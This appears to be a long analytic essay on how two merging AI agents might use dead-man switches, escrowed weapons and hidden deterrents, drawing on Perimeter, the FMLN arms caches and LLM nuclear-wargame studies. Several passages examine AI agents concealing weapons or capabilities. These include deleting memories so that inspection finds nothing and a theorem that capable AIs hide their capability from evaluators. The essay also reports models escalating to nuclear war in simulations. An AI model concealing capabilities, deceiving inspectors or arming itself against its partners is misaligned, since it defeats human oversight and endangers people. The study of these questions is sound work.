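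Finally, someone should be able to cancel the action if the alarm proves false. A betrayer would try to forge the cancellation. One of Schneier's readers proposed splitting the cancellation key among a committee, so that no member could use it alone. *dead man switch* (Gühring, 2013), a message to a cryptography mailing list, suggested the same technique for the trigger. Trusted people each hold a share of a key, and combine their shares if they believe that the owner is dead or in prison. If any three members of a five-member committee can cancel, the committee can lose two and still do so. But a betrayer that corrupts three can cancel justified retaliation, and if an accident cuts off three, the other two cannot stop a mistaken one.

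### Telling a completed merger from a betrayal

In 2019, a software developer called Davis Lu attacked his employer with a hidden switch. Lu worked for a company in Ohio that had reduced his responsibilities the year before. He planted code on its network that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. He called it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's directory of user accounts. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network* (2025), the code activated when the company put Lu on leave and asked for his laptop. Thousands of users around the world lost access, and Lu received a four-year prison sentence. (An earlier announcement by the US Department of Justice gives the trigger as his dismissal.)

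Lu's code treated his active account as its sign of life and apparently checked nothing else before firing. It would presumably also have fired if he had resigned on good terms or if an administrator had disabled his account by mistake.

In a successful merger, the holder hands over its resources and shuts down, so its signals stop and its factories start taking orders from someone else. Most of this would also happen in a betrayal. The holder could turn the device off just before shutting down, but then it would have no protection against a betrayal discovered later, such as a hidden flaw in the successor. If it leaves the device on, the device needs a test that distinguishes a completed merger from a betrayal.

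No published work appears to offer such a test, so the candidates here are inferences from how switches and mergers work. One is a farewell code, which the holder sends when it is satisfied and ready to shut down. A betrayer could forge the code if it had found the key while inspecting the holder. Even a genuine code shows only that the holder was satisfied at the time, and it would have been just as satisfied if it had missed a well-hidden flaw.

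The successor could instead send a code or take over the regular sign of life. Either would show that the successor was running, but a corrupted successor could send the same signals.

The device might check the successor's program against a stored fingerprint of the agreed code, which is a short number computed from the whole program that changes if anyone alters it. This would expose a betrayer that had substituted another program, but not one that had hidden a flaw in the code before both agents approved it. The check would also depend on the successor's hardware correctly reporting which program it was running. If the successor later made a harmless improvement to its own code, the fingerprint would no longer match and the device might fire.

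Results may be harder to fake than messages. The staple agent's device could count the staples the successor makes, but a patient betrayer could make staples until the device stood down and then stop. To rule this out, the device would have to watch for a long time, with a risk of accident throughout. An ordinary shortage of steel could also look like a breach.

Independent witnesses could vote on whether the merger had succeeded. If the merging agents were the last two powerful ones, they would have to build these witnesses themselves, and one agent could hide flaws in them just as it could in the successor. The device could instead turn itself off on an agreed date. A betrayer would then have no evidence to forge, but the betrayer could wait for the date to pass or delay the handover until then.

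Forgery weakens deterrence. Suppose retaliation would otherwise work with probability q of 0.8, but the betrayer has a 30 percent chance of faking completion. Then q falls to 0.56, and the loss D needed to deter betrayal rises from 50 to about 71. If the chance of a successful forgery is above about 44 percent, q falls below the minimum of 0.44 and no weapon is destructive enough to deter betrayal.

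A combination of tests would be harder to forge, but an honest merger would also be more likely to fail one of them by accident. The holder must therefore decide what the device should do if evidence is missing. If it fires unless it receives proof of completion, a betrayer cannot escape by cutting communications, but a broken antenna could make it fire after a successful merger. Requiring proof of betrayal before it fires would prevent that accident, but would let a betrayer escape by blocking the evidence.

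### Perimeter

During the Cold War, Soviet engineers designed a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to retaliate after an American nuclear strike had killed Soviet leaders. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes how it reportedly worked, based largely on interviews with former Soviet officers.

The system was to stay off until someone activated it in a crisis. A network of sensors would then monitor for the light, radiation, seismic shocks and pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff, the military high command. If no order to halt came within a set time, reported as 15 minutes to an hour, it would give launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker. The officers would launch communication rockets, which would fly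 over the country and transmit launch codes to missiles in hardened silos.

Perimeter had all five parts of a dead-man switch, but in this account the only thing it did automatically was transfer authority. People would still have made the final decision, but they would have been relatively junior officers acting without the usual chain of command.

A human decision can prevent a disaster. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported, with the "highest" confidence, that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought the chance of a real attack was about even, but he reported a malfunction. People can also trust machines too much. Horowitz and his co-authors give the example of American Patriot missile crews, who had the final say over whether to fire but shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 because they trusted an automated radar that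 had misidentified them.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret from the United States, which is strange if its purpose was to deter an American attack. Former Soviet officers said its purpose was to keep Soviet leaders from launching hastily on an unclear warning. Those leaders might feel that they had to launch their missiles at once or lose them, but they could wait if retaliation was assured even after their deaths. Nicholas Thompson, who wrote about the system for *Wired*, also attributes the secrecy to general Soviet secretiveness and a fear that the Americans would find a way to disable it. But in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), he stresses that the Soviets built it "to deter themselves".

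Some evidence suggests that Soviet leaders needed this reassurance. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer interviewed by Hines and colleagues, said that well-informed leaders preferred to strike first because they did not believe their forces could absorb an attack and then respond effectively. Another interviewee, General Varfolomei Korobushin, said that satellites could detect a missile attack about 30 minutes before impact, but that his side did not treat it as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. Waiting for radar used up about half the available time.

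A switch might similarly restrain a merging agent that may otherwise betray its partner first out of fear. The Soviet leaders presumably cared whether their country would strike back, but an agent that wants only staples gains nothing from revenge. The switch can calm such an agent only by making it think its partner is less likely to betray it, which depends on what the partner knows about the switch.

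It is uncertain how automatic Perimeter was. In December 1992, Korobushin told Hines that a system already in place could launch all the remaining missiles without anyone pushing a button. Nine months later, Surikov, who said he and his subordinates had designed the system, told Hines that the automatic trigger "was never realized". Surikov said the armed forces' chief of staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

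The two men may have been talking about different versions. Perhaps the military rejected a fully automatic trigger but adopted a system with officers in the bunker, though that would not explain why Korobushin said that nobody had to push a button. Horowitz and his co-authors note that several sources confirm an active system but are ambiguous about how much of it was automatic. Hines and his colleagues wrote up both conversations from notes, not recordings, and warn that their interviews vary in detail and completeness.

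Other accounts also rest mainly on interviews. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) relies on Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel. The British newspaper The Independent reported that the American analyst Bruce Blair had interviewed scientists who developed the system, and that US officials had corroborated important details. On 13 November 1984, US intelligence observed the launches of a communication rocket and a remotely fired long-range missile, 40 minutes apart. The launches are good evidence that the rockets worked, but they do not show what would have triggered them in a war.

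### False alarms and missed betrayals

Nuclear forces must always be ready to launch on command and must never launch by mistake. The political scientist Scott Sagan considers it effectively impossible to meet both demands. Adding confirming conditions to a dead-man switch involves a similar trade-off, because they make it less likely to fire by mistake but more likely to fail when it should fire.

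Suppose a device relies on a single sensor. On each check, the sensor has a 10 percent chance of reporting a betrayal when there is none, and a 95 percent chance of detecting a real one. If the device instead uses three independent sensors of this kind and fires only when all three report a betrayal, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. But the chance of detecting a real betrayal also falls, to 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 percent.

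Missed betrayals lower q, so the threat must be larger. The table assumes that the weapon has a 90 percent chance of success at each step: surviving the first attack, acting once the device has detected the betrayal, and getting through.

| Rule for firing | False alarm per check | Detection | q | Loss D needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10% | 95% | 0.69 | 58 |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 99% | 0.72 | 55 |
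| All three | 0.1% | 86% | 0.63 | 64 |
| All four | 0.01% | 81% | 0.59 | 67 |

If the sensors are independent, extra conditions seem worthwhile. Adding a fourth sensor to a device with three makes false alarms ten times rarer and raises D only from 64 to 67.

Real sensors often share a point of failure, such as a power supply or a communications network. If a shared fault makes all of them report a betrayal on 1 percent of checks, the device will raise false alarms at least that often, however many sensors it has. Preconceptions can have the same effect. In the 1980s, a KGB computer program called VRYAN was supposed to warn Soviet leaders when they needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply data that matched the leaders' fears, and the program's output reinforced those fears. Similarly, three sensors designed by one suspicious agent could all mistake the same innocent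 event for a betrayal.

The agents would also have to guess the error rates. Horowitz and his co-authors point out that nobody can train a warning system on examples of pre-emptive nuclear attack, because none has ever happened. There are no examples of AI mergers either, whether honest or treacherous. The agents could run simulations, but those would include only the kinds of betrayal they had thought of.

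A vulnerable agent may accept more false alarms. Horowitz and his co-authors expect countries with insecure nuclear forces to take greater risks with automation, and report that Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack than about a false alarm. In a merger, each agent becomes more vulnerable as it gives its resources away. It may therefore want to loosen its switch's firing conditions late in the process, when an accident would waste the most work.

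### How accidents use up the gain from merging

Suppose each agent has a switch that checks three independent sensors once a day. Each switch then has a 0.001 chance of misfiring per day. Suppose also that any misfire leaves both agents with nothing, perhaps because the other agent's switch classifies the accident as a betrayal and fires back.

If two switches each have a 0.1 percent chance of misfiring on any given day, the chance that at least one misfires within n days is 1 − 0.999²ⁿ, or about 2 percent over 10 days and 18 percent over 100. Each agent gets 50 from a completed merger and 40 from staying apart, so the accident risk cancels the gain from merging when 50 × 0.999²ⁿ falls to 40, after about 112 days. Agents that expect the merger to take longer should not start it with these switches, even if both are sure that neither will cheat.

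The time limit depends heavily on the design. It is 112 days for switches with three sensors that must all agree. If any two of the three could trigger a switch by indicating a betrayal, the gain would disappear in about 4 days. With four sensors that all had to agree, it would last about 1,116 days. But if each switch also had a shared fault that caused a false alarm on 1 percent of days, the limit would be about 10 days with three sensors and 11 with four, even if all the sensors had to agree. Checking every hour instead of every day, with the same independent risk at each check, would reduce the 112-day limit to less than 5 days.

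Transferring resources in small instalments takes longer, which raises the risk of an accident. If a single 10-day transfer carries a 2 percent risk, ten instalments of 10 days each carry an 18 percent risk in total.

Accidents also make betrayal more tempting. At the start of a 100-day merger, an honest agent's expected payoff is only about 41, because there is an 18 percent risk that everything will be lost. An agent that cheats at once and turns off its own switch avoids most of that risk. Its expected gain from cheating rises from 40 to about 49, so if q is 0.8, deterring it requires a D of about 61 instead of 50.

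The simplest precaution is to keep the switch off for as long as possible. Hines asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could trigger the Soviet system, and Korobushin answered that it was off and would be turned on only in a crisis. But a crisis can last for years. Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party defence official, said in the same conversation that his department had regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period. Merging agents could agree to turn on their switches only when the first irreplaceable asset moved, but the switches would then have to stay on until a reliable test showed that the merger was complete.

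### Third parties that want the switch to fire

Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, leaked many secret documents to journalists in 2013. He reportedly gave encrypted copies of his files to several people and arranged for them to receive the key if something happened to him. He meant to remove any incentive for the United States to kill him, but the arrangement could give other people a reason to kill him if they wanted the documents released. The security expert Bruce Schneier said that in Snowden's place he would worry more about those people.

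Several of Schneier's readers disagreed, pointing out that the switch would give the United States a reason to protect Snowden from everyone else. Another argued that a killer would need a good idea of what was in the files to be sure that their release would not harm the killer too. Slashdot's *Intelligence Officials Fear Snowden's 'Doomsday' Cache*, quoting Reuters, later reported that at least three people held the passwords, which worked only for a short time each day. Some security experts doubted this.

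A third agent competing with both the paperclip agent and the staple agent would have a strong motive to trigger their switches. Their own weapons would do the damage, so the third agent would not have to defeat either of them. It might only have to block the signs of life and imitate the confirming conditions. Unlike Snowden's hypothetical killer, it could be confident of benefiting without knowing any secrets.

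Suppose such an agent has a 0.002 chance per day of triggering one of the switches, in addition to the ordinary accident risk. The gain from merging then disappears after about 56 days instead of 112. The risk could be much higher, because accidents happen at random but a saboteur can study the device and wait for a good opportunity.

Each merging agent would have a reason to protect its partner, as Schneier's readers suggested of the United States, and this might encourage the agents to cooperate. But to guard its partner's signals, an agent might need access to the equipment that sends them, which would also help it forge them.

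### Leaving the decision to an AI

Perimeter reportedly left the last decision to people. Two merging AI agents may have no people they both trust, so they might want an AI to decide instead. Researchers have not tested AIs in this role, but they have put language models in charge of imaginary countries during nuclear crises.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves, each acting as the leader of a nuclear power. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

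At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

Payne also built accidents into the game. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of turning into a more extreme one. The side responsible knew that it was an accident, but its opponent saw only the result. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that an accident turned into all-out war. (Some of Payne's footnotes describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen the war, but the main text contradicts them.) A merging agent whose switch misfired would also have trouble showing that it had not meant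 to attack.

GPT-5.2 played very differently when a game had a deadline. Without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against other models. With one, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six games out of eight. This is a poor sign for a merger, which ends with a deadline for both agents. However, the games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story.

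The rules may also have encouraged aggression. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side could win the game by gaining enough of it. The models played characters loosely based on Cold War leaders, one of whom had a high tolerance for risk. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every pattern, and newer models have since replaced these three.

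*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found more restraint. It gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, with different countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers and to threaten nuclear use in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. Much of the difference may be because each question was a single multiple-choice decision, so no opponent could provoke a model over many turns as in Payne's games.

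The models' inconsistency is more troubling for a dead-man switch. Jensen and his colleagues asked every question five times, changing only the order of the options. A model gave the same answer all five times on just 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent it gave a mix of nuclear and non-nuclear answers. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea, but 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and his colleagues caution that some of this difference may be strategically sensible, and they had no human answers for comparison.

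Even the language of the question can affect whether a model recommends a strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a game where two fictional countries compete for a resource and only one has nuclear weapons. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

These experiments suggest some precautions, though they do not show how a future AI would judge a betrayal. The merging agents could ask a model the same question many times and require near-unanimous answers before firing. This would reduce random errors, but it would not help if the model made the same mistake every time, and a betrayer that knew of such a mistake could exploit it. The agents could also let the model ask for more evidence. When Jensen and his colleagues added a "none of the above" option to a small sample of the escalation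 questions, the models chose it 19 percent of the time. Across all the subjects tested, the models often used it to combine options or attach conditions.

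## Whether a hidden deterrent can deter

Even a perfect dead-man switch can't deter a betrayer that doesn't know about it. It can only punish the betrayal afterward. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will answer any nuclear attack by destroying all life on Earth, but the Americans learn about it only after one of their generals has ordered an attack. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film to introduce a problem that real armed forces face. Some weapons work only while the enemy doesn't know about them, so a government that reveals them as a deterrent may make them useless.

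A merging agent has another reason for secrecy. If it has promised to hand over everything it controls, keeping a weapon breaches the agreement.

### How strongly a partner must suspect a weapon

Suppose the staple agent has hidden a weapon that would cost a betrayer everything it holds, so that D is 90, and that retaliation works with a probability q of 0.8. A paperclip agent that was certain of the weapon would expect to lose 72 through retaliation, well over the 40 it would gain by cheating. If it only thinks that the weapon exists with probability h, it expects to lose 72h. Betrayal then does not pay if

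72h ≥ 40, or h ≥ 0.56 approximately.

The paperclip agent must therefore think that the weapon probably exists. For a smaller weapon to deter, the suspicion must be stronger. If D is 60, h must be at least 0.83, and if D is 50, the paperclip agent must be certain. Early in the merger, when a betrayer would end up with only 60 and gain only 10, a weapon that destroyed all 60 would deter at an h of about 0.21. A vague suspicion could therefore be enough to deter betrayal early in the merger but not later.

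A rational partner may have little reason to be so suspicious. A weapon that stays hidden cannot change the partner's behaviour, since the partner's suspicion is the same whether or not the weapon exists. Revenge brings no staples either, so an agent that cares only about staples has no reason to put resources into such a weapon, and a partner that can work this out will set h close to 0. The argument fails if the agent has some other reason to be armed. It might have old weapons that take no resources to keep, or it might plan to reveal the weapon later.

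### Concealing or revealing the weapon

The staple agent could remove all doubt by showing its partner the weapon, but the partner could then look for a defence. If a defence cut q from 0.8 to 0.4, the expected loss would be 36 and the partner would again expect to gain from betrayal.

The United States faced a similar choice in the 1960s, when it became very good at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines. It kept this ability secret for fear that the Soviet Union would make its submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability.

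Green and Long conclude in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if another capability could do the same job and if the adversary might be unable to respond. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a way to interfere with Soviet military command systems, including those that controlled nuclear weapons. It kept the programme, called CANOPY WING, secret, apparently because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. But in 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications. This exposed Soviet lies about the incident and gave away little, because the United States had other ways to listen and the Soviet Union would have found it expensive to change its procedures and encryption.

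By these tests, a merging agent should hide a deterrent that exploits a flaw in its partner's software, because the partner could fix the flaw once it knew about it. An agent with a hundred scattered missiles could more safely reveal one to its partner.

The agent could also reveal that it has a weapon but keep the weapon's location secret, as states do with missile submarines. The table compares the options using invented values for h and q, with D at 90. The expected loss must be at least 40 to deter.

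| What the partner knows | h | q | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing definite | 0.3 | 0.8 | 22 |
| That the weapon exists, and where | 1 | 0.4 | 36 |
| That the weapon exists, but not where | 0.9 | 0.7 | 57 |

With these values, the agent deters betrayal only if it reveals the weapon's existence and conceals its position. The value of 0.9 assumes that the partner largely believes a claim it can't fully check. In the 1980s, the United States apparently did something similar with its stealth aircraft, letting the Soviet Union learn that they worked while feeding it false information about how they worked. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence that the Soviets had a system to counter them. A merging agent that copied this method would deceive its partner while asking the partner to trust it.

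Partial disclosure can also be wasteful. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that it can provoke competitors into spending on defences against a capability they only partly understand. Provoking that spending is useful against a rival but not against a partner. Each agent gains only 10 from the merger, so a paperclip agent that spent more than 10 looking for the weapon would have done better not to merge.

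The holder may also overestimate how well it has hidden the weapon. While the United States kept its tracking secret, Soviet leaders presumably thought their submarines were safer than they were. If the paperclip agent had secretly found the staple agent's weapon, it could prepare to destroy the weapon and then cheat without fear of retaliation. The staple agent would keep handing over resources because it believed it was protected.

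An agent might wait to reveal the weapon until its partner was most tempted to betray it, so that the partner had little time to find a defence. But the partner would then also learn that the agent had been breaking the agreement all along.

### Bluffing

An agent with no weapon could claim to have one. If its partner believed the claim, the bluff would deter as well as a real weapon and could never misfire. However, Green and Long expect adversaries to disbelieve unsupported claims, as an American general does in the film.

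How far a claim should raise h depends on how many unarmed agents would make it. Suppose that h is 0.3 before the claim and that every armed agent would announce its weapon. If half of unarmed agents would bluff, the announcement raises h to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.46, which is too low to deter. The announcement can raise h to 0.56 only if no more than about a third of unarmed agents would bluff. More of them probably would, since a false claim is easy to make.

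A demonstration would be more convincing. The partner could choose an empty target at the last moment for the agent to destroy. If the agent chose the target itself, such as one of its own factories, it could fake the strike by planting explosives there beforehand. A successful strike on the partner's target would show that the agent had at least one weapon, but it would use up that weapon and might reveal where it came from.

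A bluff that the partner believes also causes trouble later, because if the partner asks the agent to disarm, the agent has nothing to hand over and cannot prove that it was lying.

### Proving that nothing is hidden

Inspectors can prove that a weapon exists by finding it, but if they find nothing, they may have looked in the wrong place. Suppose h is 0.5 and a search has a 70 percent chance of finding any weapon that exists. An unsuccessful search lowers h to about 0.23. A second lowers it to about 0.08 if the two searches are independent, but they might not be, since both could miss the same hiding place. An inspection of the successor may also miss something that one agent has planted in it.

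Questioning the agent may not help either, because it could sincerely deny having a weapon. The Soviet Union's lead arms negotiator said nobody ever told him about Perimeter, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009). An AI agent might hide a weapon and then delete its memory of doing so, and its partner could then read its entire program and find no trace of the weapon.

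Searches also weaken any deterrent effect, because they reassure the partner by lowering h. Suppose that an armed agent would misuse its weapon, or set it off by accident, with probability m, and that this would leave its partner with nothing. An honest partner then expects 50(1 − hm). The partner will refuse to merge if this is below 40, and will cheat if it is below 90 − 72h (assuming that a betrayer has only retaliation to fear). If m is 0.2, any h above about 0.65 avoids both outcomes. If m is more than about 0.29, no value of h avoids both, because a suspicion strong enough to deter betrayal would also make the partner refuse the merger.

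### When honest agents also conceal

A partner that finds a hidden weapon may take it as proof of treachery, but an honest agent might have hidden one too. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) proves a related theorem about AI systems that hide how capable they are.

In the model, an AI has some probability of being highly capable and, independently, some probability of being misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with humans' goals. A highly capable AI can display its capability or accept a lower payoff to hide it. Evaluators detect the concealment with probability η. Humans then either halt the AI, which gives everyone a payoff of 0, or let it continue, which is worth V to the AI. An aligned AI may also value the benefit to humans.

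The theorem depends on three further assumptions:

- Humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, because the harm they expect from misaligned ones outweighs the benefit they expect from aligned ones.
- Highly capable AIs are rare enough that humans will let an AI continue if it appears weak.
- Hiding costs the AI less than (1 − η)V, which is the chance of escaping detection multiplied by the value of continuing.

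Under these conditions, every highly capable AI, aligned or not, hides its capability in every equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random. Humans cannot tell the two kinds apart and would halt both. An aligned AI has at least as much reason to hide as a misaligned one, because it may also care about the good it could do if it kept running. Concealment is therefore not evidence of misalignment.

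For example, suppose that humans gain 10 from a weak AI, gain 10 from a capable aligned one and lose 40 from a capable misaligned one. If 40 percent of AIs are misaligned, humans lose 10 on average from a capable AI, so they would halt it. If evaluators expose 20 percent of hiders and V is 10, capable AIs hide whenever hiding itself lowers their payoff by less than 8. Humans still let apparently weak AIs continue as long as at most about 56 percent of all AIs are capable.

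The same reasoning could apply to hidden weapons. If the paperclip agent would refuse to merge with any partner it knew to be armed, an honest staple agent with a weapon would have the same reason to hide it as a treacherous one. But a merging agent can destroy its weapon, whereas the AI in Mohseni's model cannot get rid of its capability. Being discovered may also be more dangerous in a merger. In the model, an AI that hides its capability risks only being halted, which it would also face if it were open, but a partner that finds a hidden weapon might attack.

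If the partner discovers a hidden weapon, what it should infer depends on how many honest agents hide weapons. Suppose one agent in ten is treacherous and every treacherous agent hides a weapon. If half of honest agents also hide one, finding a weapon raises the probability of treachery from 10 to about 18 percent, still below the 20 percent at which the merger stops being worthwhile. If only a quarter of honest agents hide weapons, the probability rises to about 31 percent and the partner should withdraw.

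Mohseni recommends that humans not decide whether to halt an AI based on its capability alone, because such a rule gives every capable AI a reason to hide its capability. Similarly, a merger agreement that treated every retained weapon as a betrayal would give frightened agents a reason to hide theirs.

### Reassuring the holder

A hidden deterrent could make a merger possible without deterring anyone, because it can reassure the agent that holds it. An agent that would refuse to transfer its last factories if that left it unarmed might agree if it had a weapon in reserve. Perimeter was supposed to calm Soviet leaders in much the same way.

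However, the reassurance may be false. A weapon of pure revenge that the partner does not suspect leaves the probability of betrayal, b, unchanged, so the agent should still merge only if b is at most 0.2. If the weapon made the agent feel safe enough to merge when b was 0.3, the agent could expect only 35, compared with 40 from staying apart.

A hidden factory that would save 20 after a betrayal gives better grounds for confidence. When b is 0.3, an agent with such a factory expects 41 from the merger and is right to merge. But the factory only makes the agent willing to take a greater risk, and it adds the risk of being discovered. If discovery led to a war that left the agent with nothing, a 2.5 percent chance of such a war would cancel the advantage of merging. And if both agents hid factories, the successor would start with less than either expected.

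### The FMLN's hidden weapons

The Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN), an alliance of five left-wing guerrilla groups in El Salvador, hid weapons while it was supposed to be disarming after a 12-year civil war against the government. The two sides signed a peace agreement on 16 January 1992. To verify it, the United Nations enlarged ONUSAL, its mission in the country, which had been monitoring human rights there since July 1991. The FMLN was to demobilise its fighters and destroy their weapons by 31 October. The government had to carry out political and institutional reforms, including purging the army and creating a civilian police force, and to provide land in the former conflict zones.

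At first, the FMLN used its remaining strength openly as leverage. When the government fell behind on land transfers, the FMLN announced on 30 September that it would suspend demobilisation until it had new dates. The parties eventually agreed on a new deadline of 15 December. The FMLN gave ONUSAL an inventory of its weapons and became a legal political party on 14 December. The war formally ended the next day.

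On 23 May 1993, an FMLN arms cache exploded beneath a car repair shop in Managua, Nicaragua, killing two people and damaging more than a dozen houses. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Rebels’ Weapons Stash Jeopardizes Peace Process* (1993), investigators found five underground stores that held 19 anti-aircraft missiles, more than 2,000 assault rifles and hundreds of other weapons and rounds of ammunition. They also found 310 blank and fake passports, and documents about a kidnapping ring. The FMLN denied any connection to the ring. The United Nations called the explosion accidental, but the group that owned the weapons suspected sabotage.

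That group was the Popular Liberation Forces, the largest in the FMLN. Its explanations were inconsistent. In a statement of 2 June, reprinted in the *Documentación* section of the journal *Estudios Centroamericanos*, it admitted responsibility for the weapons but said it had never meant to keep arms for political pressure. Its leader, Salvador Sánchez Cerén, later wrote to the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, that "profound distrust" of the army had obliged the group to hide "a last bargaining chip" to guarantee that the government would honour the accords. He added that the group had intended to give up the weapons but had not got round to it.

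Boutros-Ghali had already written to the FMLN on 12 June that a deliberate attempt at deception had put his credibility in doubt. He had declared that El Salvador had left its armed peace behind because the FMLN had repeatedly assured him that its weapons inventory was complete. The Security Council called the hidden weapons the gravest violation of the accords so far, and the government campaigned to ban the FMLN from politics. Other groups within the FMLN accused the Popular Liberation Forces of lying, until it emerged that those groups had kept weapons too.

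The peace survived. In July, the Security Council agreed with Boutros-Ghali that cancelling or suspending the FMLN's status as a party could severely damage the peace process. The FMLN promised to disclose its remaining weapons and destroy them by 4 August. It missed that date, but ONUSAL verified that the work was complete on 18 August. Peace Accords Matrix's *Disarmament*, which draws on the Secretary-General's reports, counts 114 caches inside and outside El Salvador. The FMLN remained a legal party and won 21 of the 84 seats in the legislature in March 1994, behind the governing party's 39.

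There is no sign that the hidden weapons deterred the government from anything. A bargaining chip gives the other side no reason to bargain unless that side knows about it. The weapons may have reassured the Popular Liberation Forces enough to demobilise, as Sánchez Cerén's letter suggests. But the letter came after the weapons were discovered, when the group needed to justify keeping them, and nobody knows whether the group would have refused to disarm without a hidden stockpile.

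Serrano (1993), in *Repercussions of the Managua Arms Cache*, argued that the discovery weakened the FMLN's ability to press the government to comply and let the government draw attention away from its own breaches. According to Serrano, the government also used the opportunity to commit new breaches, appointing an army captain as deputy director of what was supposed to be a civilian police force and changing the order in which the police would take over the country's districts. The government did complete its overdue purge of the army soon after the explosion, but Serrano attributed its concessions mainly to pressure from the United States, which could withhold military aid.

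The episode also shows how hard it is to verify that nothing is hidden. ONUSAL certified the FMLN's disarmament in December 1992, but ONUSAL's chief, Augusto Ramírez Ocampo, later revealed that the FMLN had surrendered only about 70 percent of its weapons by then. In August 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Says Salvadoran Rebels Have Given Up Their Weapons*, he would say only that he was "hopeful" the new list was complete. President Alfredo Cristiani remained sceptical. The FMLN had also reported about 3.5 percent of its original inventory as lost or stolen, a claim that inspectors would have found hard to check. Inspected storage would have let them count the weapons inside, but not any that the FMLN had left out.

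Two merging AI agents might not recover as easily from a discovery like this. By May 1993, the FMLN's fighters had demobilised and its leaders were preparing for an election, so the government had little reason to fear an immediate attack. The United Nations also investigated, supervised the destruction of the weapons and argued against expelling the FMLN from politics. Merging agents may have no outsider to do this, and an agent that found its partner's weapon during the exposed interval might have to decide at once whether to strike first.

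## Placing the retaliation in escrow or inside the successor

A hidden weapon can cause a crisis if the other agent finds it, and an agent that holds a weapon openly may use it for extortion. Two merging agents could try to avoid both dangers by putting their weapons where neither can use them freely. They could lock the weapons in a vault and agree on when their owner may take them out, or they could program the successor to retaliate against an agent that fails to hand over its resources.

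### Designing a vault

The agents have to decide who holds the key. If the staple agent keeps the key to its own weapon, it doesn't have to rely on anyone else, but only the fear of discovery stops it from taking the weapon out. If the paperclip agent holds the key, the weapon cannot deter the paperclip agent. If the vault opens only with a key from each of them, a betrayer can keep it shut by withholding its own. A third party could hold the key, provided that both agents trust it and neither can overpower it.

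Both agents also plan to shut down at the end, after which neither can use a key. The vault can then offer protection only if a custodian or a dead-man switch can open it, and either could make a mistake.

The vault could have a lock strong enough to keep the owner out, or a weaker lock with an alarm that warns the other agent when the owner opens it. An alarm lets the owner rearm in an emergency. The agents must then agree on which events, such as a missed transfer, entitle the owner to open the vault, and on when somebody should destroy the contents.

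A vault is easier to attack than a hidden weapon because the other agent knows where the vault is. Suppose a betrayer has a 50 percent chance of destroying a vault before anyone can open it, and the other three steps in retaliation (noticing the betrayal, acting on it and getting through) each succeed 90 percent of the time. The probability q that retaliation works is about 0.36. This is below the minimum of 0.44, so no weapon could deter betrayal. With three vaults, each holding a weapon that could do the whole job, at least one survives 87.5 percent of the time if the attacks on them are independent. That raises q to about 0.64, and a loss D of about 63 is enough to deter betrayal.

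### How long recovery should take

The time needed to recover an escrowed deterrent, R, has both an upper and a lower limit. The deterrent is useless if the betrayer can secure its gains before the victim rearms, but escrow doesn't prevent a surprise attack if the owner can rearm instantly and unnoticed.

Suppose a betrayer needs C days to put its gains beyond the reach of retaliation, and the victim notices the betrayal after b days. Suppose also that an agent takes d days to notice that its partner has opened a vault, and then needs w days to protect itself, for instance by scattering its assets. Custody works for both agents if

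d + w < R < C − b.

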